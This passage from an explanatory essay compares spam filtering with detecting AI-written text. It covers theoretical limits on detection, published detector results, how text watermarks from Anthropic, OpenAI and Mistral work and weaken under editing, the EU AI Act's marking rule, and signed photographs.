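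The two problems also differ in how people find out the right answer. Google's FAQ leaves it to recipients to decide what kind of message they have received, so a "report spam" click is close to being right by definition. Whether a person wrote an essay is a fact about the past that a teacher often can't check. Detection companies can get training examples by generating AI text themselves. Pangram, for instance, takes a human restaurant review and asks a language model to write a matching one. But these companies don't get millions of reliable reports each day on which texts their detectors misjudged, so they may be slow to notice that a new rewriting tool evades detection.

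Even someone who knows exactly how a text was written may not be able to say whether it counts as human or AI writing. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) lists writers who use AI only to correct grammar, who write every sentence themselves from an AI outline, or who rebuild each paragraph of an AI draft. The paper is itself another example, since GPT-5.6 Pro proposed early structures and wrote parts of early drafts, and Schnell then rewrote most sections and checked the sources and mathematics. A detector has to label such a paper human, AI, or something in between, and institutions could reasonably draw those lines in different places.

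A detector's mistake can also do much more harm than a spam filter's. If Gmail puts a real message in the spam folder, the recipient can find it and mark it as legitimate, but a student whose essay is flagged can be accused of misconduct. Schnell points out that several steps separate the flag from the accusation: the text resembles AI output, an AI produced it, this student used the AI, and doing so broke the rules. Each step needs its own evidence, and the detector helps with the first two at most.

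The risk of a false accusation also depends on how common AI text is. In Schnell's example, a detector catches 95% of AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 100 of 10,000 essays are by AI, it flags 95 of those and 495 of the human essays, so only about 16% of the flagged essays are by AI. If half the essays are by AI, the figure is 95%. If 45% are, matching spam's share of email, it is about 94%. Filtering spam is therefore easier than detecting AI essays in a class where few students cheat, even if mistakes are equally harmful in both.

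Finally, much AI use is legitimate, while few people defend unsolicited bulk mail. Schneier and Sanders see no problem with a job seeker who uses AI to polish a cover letter or a scientist who uses it for help writing in English, because wealthier people have long paid for such help. They object to a lobbyist who generates hundreds of letters and passes them off as the views of individual citizens. Detecting AI can't separate these cases, because they differ in what the person does with the text.

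### A limit on any detector, and the reply

The concern that AI text need not contain anything distinctive also has a mathematical form. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) proved a limit on detection that depends on the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text. TV is half the sum, over all possible texts, of the size of the difference between the probability that the AI would write a text and the probability that a human would. It is 0 if the two sources write identically and 1 if no text could come from both. If an AI wrote in a smooth style 60% of the time, humans did so 40% of the time, and nothing else distinguished them, TV would be 0.2.

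The limit applies to a detector's AUROC, the probability that it gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. For every detector,

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 0.2, this is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02, or 0.68. The share of AI text that a detector catches can exceed the share of human text it wrongly flags by at most TV. AUROC is the average catch rate across all false positive rates, so averaging the highest catch rate this limit allows, capped at 100%, gives the formula. At a TV of 0.2, a detector that flags 1% of human text catches at most 21% of AI text. To catch 90% at the same false positive rate, it needs a TV of at least 0.89.

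The theorem holds for any two sources, but it doesn't give the TV between real AI and human writing. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that more advanced models will come closer to human text, and they concede that this is hard to test. They found that larger models had a smaller TV on artificial data. They found the same for four sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, after sorting its vocabulary into five groups to make the calculation possible. This is fairly weak evidence about current chatbots, which companies train to give helpful answers as well as to imitate human text. Spero told McKenzie that he could distinguish Claude's writing from ChatGPT's just by the shape of the paragraphs, so a model can become more capable and still keep a recognisable style. But someone who wants to evade detection can already reduce TV with a rewriting tool.

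*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) replied that a detector often has more than one text to work with. If the texts are independent and all come from the same source, the TV between whole collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of texts grows, provided that the two sources differ at all. In the example of smooth and rough styles, the best detector is wrong about 40% of the time on one text. Given 100 posts from one account, a detector that guesses AI when more than 50 are smooth is wrong only about 2% of the time. The number of texts needed grows with 1/TV², so if the TV between AI and human writing halves, the detector needs about four times as many.

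Longer texts can help in the same way, although the sentences in an essay are not independent. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their result to dependent samples, but detection still requires a lasting difference between human and AI text. Their main example is a Twitter account with many posts. It is plausible that all the posts come from a single source if the account is a fully automated bot, but less so if a person uses AI for some of them. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of the field, contrasts such accounts with a student's essay, where no further samples may be available.

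Schnell sees no contradiction between the two results, because Sadasivan and colleagues ask what happens as AI and human writing become more alike, while Chakraborty and colleagues ask how much evidence is needed to detect the remaining difference. The bot account is also the case most like email spam, since a platform can see many messages from one sender and can remove the account. A teacher with a single essay can still gather more evidence by asking the student to explain the argument or apply it to a new example. This tests whether the student understands the essay, which may be what the teacher wanted to know.

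## How AI detectors and watermarks have fared, 2023 to December 2026

Early AI detectors did badly. OpenAI released one in January 2023 and withdrew it that July. By the company's own figures, it caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. Text detectors have improved a lot since then, at least on text that nobody has tried to disguise.

### How developers train a text detector

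Current detectors learn from examples, as Graham's filter did, but developers often pair each human text with one that a language model wrote on the same subject, as Pangram did with restaurant reviews. Without the pairing, the detector might learn to distinguish subjects instead of human and AI writing. A neural network adjusts its weights until its scores separate the two groups. Unlike naive Bayes, it can use word order as well as the words themselves. The developer then chooses a threshold by checking how many human texts would score above it.

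A detector can go out of date when someone releases a new language model or a new rewriting tool, which rephrases AI text so that detectors miss it. The developer then generates text with the new model or tool, adds it to the training data and retrains the detector. The filter in Dalvi and colleagues' repeated game adapted in much the same way after every round.

*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 detectors on more than six million texts from 11 language models, with some of the texts altered in 11 ways. Altered text easily fooled the detectors, as did text from models missing from their training data. Even a change in a familiar model's settings could fool them. The language models and detectors in the study are now old.

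### Outside tests and Pangram's own figures

A more recent paper, *Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (Roy, Singh and colleagues, 2026), reports on a competition to distinguish New York Times articles from AI counterparts generated by six language models. The teams had about 51,000 texts for training, and the organisers scored them on about 11,000 others. The measure was F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of target texts caught and has a maximum of 1. The best team scored 1.0000, which looks almost too good, and five of the 11 teams scored above 0.99. Naming the model behind each AI text was harder, but the best team scored 0.9531, which fits Spero's remark that models have recognisable styles.

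Human and AI writing in this collection must have overlapped very little, so the limit that Sadasivan and colleagues proved did not prevent detection there. But the test was easy because the training and test texts came from the same newspaper and the same six models, which date from 2023 and 2024. The findings also describe no trial on rewritten text. The organisers' baseline had a language model paraphrase each text and counted the edits, because models tend to change their own writing less than people's. It scored only 0.53 with one method of setting the threshold and about 0.85 with another.

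In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) of the University of Chicago compared three commercial detectors and an open-source one on several genres. They made the test harder by including passages of under 50 words and text from a rewriting tool. The commercial detectors did better than the open-source one. Pangram's almost never mistook human writing for AI text or missed AI text, and was the only one that could keep false positives to 0.5% or less without missing much more AI text.

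Pangram's own figures for 2026 are better still, with about one false positive per 10,000 human texts. The company says it catches over 99% of Claude's writing and 90–95% of AI text after rewriting. In Schnell's example of 10,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI, a detector that only just met the 0.5% limit would flag about 50 human essays and 99 AI ones, so about a third of its flags would be wrong. At one false positive in 10,000, it would flag about one human essay. How much a teacher can trust a flag therefore depends heavily on whether Pangram's figure holds for that teacher's students, and an outside test would need tens of thousands of human essays to confirm it.

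On the same figures, rewriting raises the share of AI text that the detector misses from under 1% to between 5% and 10%. The detector still catches at least 90% of rewritten AI text, much better than the pessimists of 2023 expected. That rate probably overstates how well it does against someone who tests several drafts first, and doesn't cover tools that Pangram hasn't seen yet.

### How a text watermark works

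These detectors rely on differences between AI and human writing that AI companies didn't create on purpose and might remove. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that the AI system adds deliberately, so it can work no matter how closely the model's style resembles a person's.

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and often several tokens would fit. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Normally the model picks one at random. A watermark makes that choice depend partly on a secret key.

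*Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* (2026) describes the easiest version to follow, the "green list" scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues. Before each token, the software uses a formula to turn the last few tokens into a seemingly random number, then uses that number to split the vocabulary into green and red tokens. It adds a fixed amount to the model's score for every green token. If "overcast" and "grey" each had a 50% probability and only "grey" was green, adding 1 to its score would raise its probability to 73%. The next token gets a new split, so "grey" isn't favoured throughout the text and a reader sees nothing odd.

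Someone with the key can recreate every split and count the green tokens. If a fraction *γ* of the vocabulary is green each time, and a text of *n* tokens contains *H* green ones, the test statistic is

*z* = (*H* − *γn*) / √(*γ*(1 − *γ*)*n*)

The numerator is the surplus of green tokens over what chance would produce, and the denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and the watermark raises the share of green tokens to 60%. In 400 tokens, human writing should contain about 200 green tokens, give or take 10. A key holder who accepts a 1% false positive rate flags any text with more than about 223. Watermarked texts average 240, so the test catches about 96% of them. With only 200 tokens, the threshold is about 116 and watermarked texts average 120, so the test catches about 70%.

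Claude's watermark uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. Methods of this kind go back to a 2022 proposal by Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI. They replace the random number that normally picks each word with one computed from the key and the preceding words, so on average the watermark doesn't make any word more likely. Anthropic cites a trial in which Google DeepMind gave some Gemini users watermarked answers and found no significant difference in their ratings.

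OpenAI announced its own watermarking method, textGrain, in October 2026. Xiang Li, the first author of the technical paper, explained it to China Science Daily in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026). In Li's simplified example, a model is equally likely to say that the weather is "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged across all keys, the words remain equally likely, but any one key makes the choice less random. A larger shift in the odds is easier to detect but leaves less variety when someone asks the same question twice. OpenAI measures the lost randomness as entropy, the standard measure of how unpredictable a choice is, and limits how much can be lost.

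All these methods work only where the model could have chosen a different word. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only suitable next word is "Mathematica", so that word can't carry a watermark. Mathematics and computer code allow fewer choices than ordinary prose, so their watermarks are weaker.

### What editing does to the mark

In the green list scheme, changing one word also weakens the watermark signal in the words after it, because that word helped determine their splits. If each split depends on the two preceding tokens, a position keeps its signal only when its own token and those two are unchanged. Changing a quarter of the tokens at random leaves 0.75³, or 42%, of the positions intact. In the 400-token example, the average number of green tokens falls from 240 to 217, and the share of texts the test detects falls from 96% to about 26%.

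OpenAI's results for textGrain show a similar decline. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, at a target false positive rate of 1%, OpenAI's detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. In the editing tests, which used 400-token texts, the detector caught 92% of the unedited texts, 66% after synonyms replaced 10% of the words, and 17% after they replaced 25%, according to 樊.

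The table applies those rates to 1,000 passages of 400 tokens, of which OpenAI's models wrote 100, all with the watermark switched on.

| Words changed | AI passages flagged | Human passages flagged | Flags that are correct | AI share of unflagged passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 9 | 91% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 66 | 9 | 88% | 3.7% |
| 25% | 17 | 9 | 65% | 8.5% |

With 200-token passages and no editing, the detector would raise 80 correct flags and 9 false ones, so 90% of its flags would be correct. Editing does the most harm in the last column. If a quarter of the words have changed, 8.5% of the unflagged passages are AI-made, compared with 10% of all passages, so a negative result provides very little evidence that a person wrote the passage.

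Full paraphrasing, which keeps the meaning but changes most of the wording, also removes much of a watermark's signal. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested a research watermark on two language models and found that paraphrasing reduced detection to 34.9% on one and 57.0% on the other, although the paraphrases stayed close to the original meaning. In *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models with Learned Foresight and Balanced Bands* (2026), the detectors for three watermarks caught only 2.2–8.5% of paraphrased texts at a 1% false positive rate. These watermarks were for diffusion language models, which don't have to write from left to right, so the figures may not apply to ordinary chatbots.

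Anthropic concedes that a complete rewrite removes its mark, but adds that it is then debatable whether the text is still AI-generated. That argument is reasonable if a person did the rewriting, but much weaker if a program did.

The watermark also doesn't show how much of a text is AI work. Anthropic says the mark doesn't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. A translation by Claude carries the mark because Claude chose every word, even if all the ideas came from a human author. If Claude only proofreads a text lightly, it may contribute too few words for the mark to be detected. A teacher who finds a watermark has good evidence that a student used Claude at some stage, but still has to find out what the student used it for.

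### Who can run the test

Each company's watermark key works only for its own models, so a negative result from OpenAI's detector doesn't rule out that Claude wrote the text. The watermark is added when the model picks its words, after training, so someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer can leave it out.

OpenAI gives only approved researchers and expert organisations access to its detector. Li told 樊 that with an open detector, attackers could keep submitting and revising a text until the mark disappeared. Lowd and Meek's spammer did this with a test account. A closed detector blocks that method, which is an advantage over detectors like Pangram's that students can try at home. But it also keeps out most of the teachers and editors who might want to check a text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a compromise, a private preview open to groups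 such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and educational organisations.

### The EU's marking duty

AI companies are introducing these watermarks now largely because of European law. Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect it as artificial. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). Companies that break the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower of the two limits applies.

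The law requires robust marking only "as far as this is technically feasible", so a watermark doesn't have to survive every rewrite. It also exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially change the user's input. ACS, the Australian computing society, notes a further exception for very short text.

Companies are complying in different ways. Anthropic marks text from supported models worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the watermark to one region. By early December it had extended the watermark to many models from before August, though it may not work reliably on some of the older ones under certain settings. OpenAI is turning on its watermark by default only for eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, while business customers elsewhere can opt in. A school in Canada can therefore expect most ChatGPT essays to have no watermark. OpenAI's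 *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection early technologies with significant limitations.

On 2 December, the day the grace period ended, the French company Mistral published its own method. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* reports detection rates of 91–95% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, a tenth of OpenAI's target. Each company ran its own tests, so these figures can't show which method is better. If Mistral's false positive rate holds up, the 900 human passages in the table would produce about one false flag instead of nine.

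### Who wants the mark to survive

Sender authentication worked for email partly because honest senders wanted it. A bank that signs its messages gets them delivered and is harder to impersonate. Once enough legitimate senders had adopted authentication, a missing signature became a reason to reject a message.

A text watermark creates the opposite incentive, because someone passing off AI work as their own wants it removed. The AI company adds the watermark, but the person who hands in the work controls the text after that. A teacher also can't treat a missing watermark as suspicious, because human writing doesn't have one either.

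Watermarks can still be useful. Many people paste a chatbot's answer unchanged because they see nothing wrong with that or can't be bothered to edit it, and Li expects textGrain to work mainly against this careless copying. A lot of careless spam was easy to filter too. But the people who try hardest to deceive are also the most likely to remove the watermark.

### Images and signed photographs

Image detectors have also performed poorly outside the laboratory. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on images, video and audio that had circulated online in 2024. The AUROC of open-source image detectors was 45% lower than on older test collections. A drop that size would take a detector from 0.95 to about 0.52, where guessing scores 0.5. Commercial detectors did better but still fell short of human forensic analysts. The fakes came from newer generators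 than those in the older collections, and images shared online have often been compressed and resized, which can destroy the faint traces a detector needs.

AI companies mark images in two ways. OpenAI, for example, attaches signed metadata that records where a file came from and how it was edited, using an open standard called C2PA. It also embeds an invisible SynthID watermark in the picture itself. A screenshot, a change of file format or an upload can remove the metadata, but the watermark may survive. Both marks have the same incentive problem as a text watermark.

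The incentives for a genuine photograph are much closer to those of email. Camera makers and photo-editing software use C2PA too, so a news photographer can publish a picture with a signed record of its origin. The photographer wants that record to survive, just as a bank wants the signature on its email to reach the recipient. A forger would have to fake a valid signature, which is much harder than deleting one.

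Email is still well ahead. Gmail can reject unauthenticated mail, but a picture editor can't reject every unsigned photograph, because too many genuine ones have no signature or lose it on the way to the viewer. A valid signature also doesn't prove that a picture is honest, since someone can stage a scene or photograph a fake on a screen, so picture editors would also need something like sender reputation for photographers and agencies.
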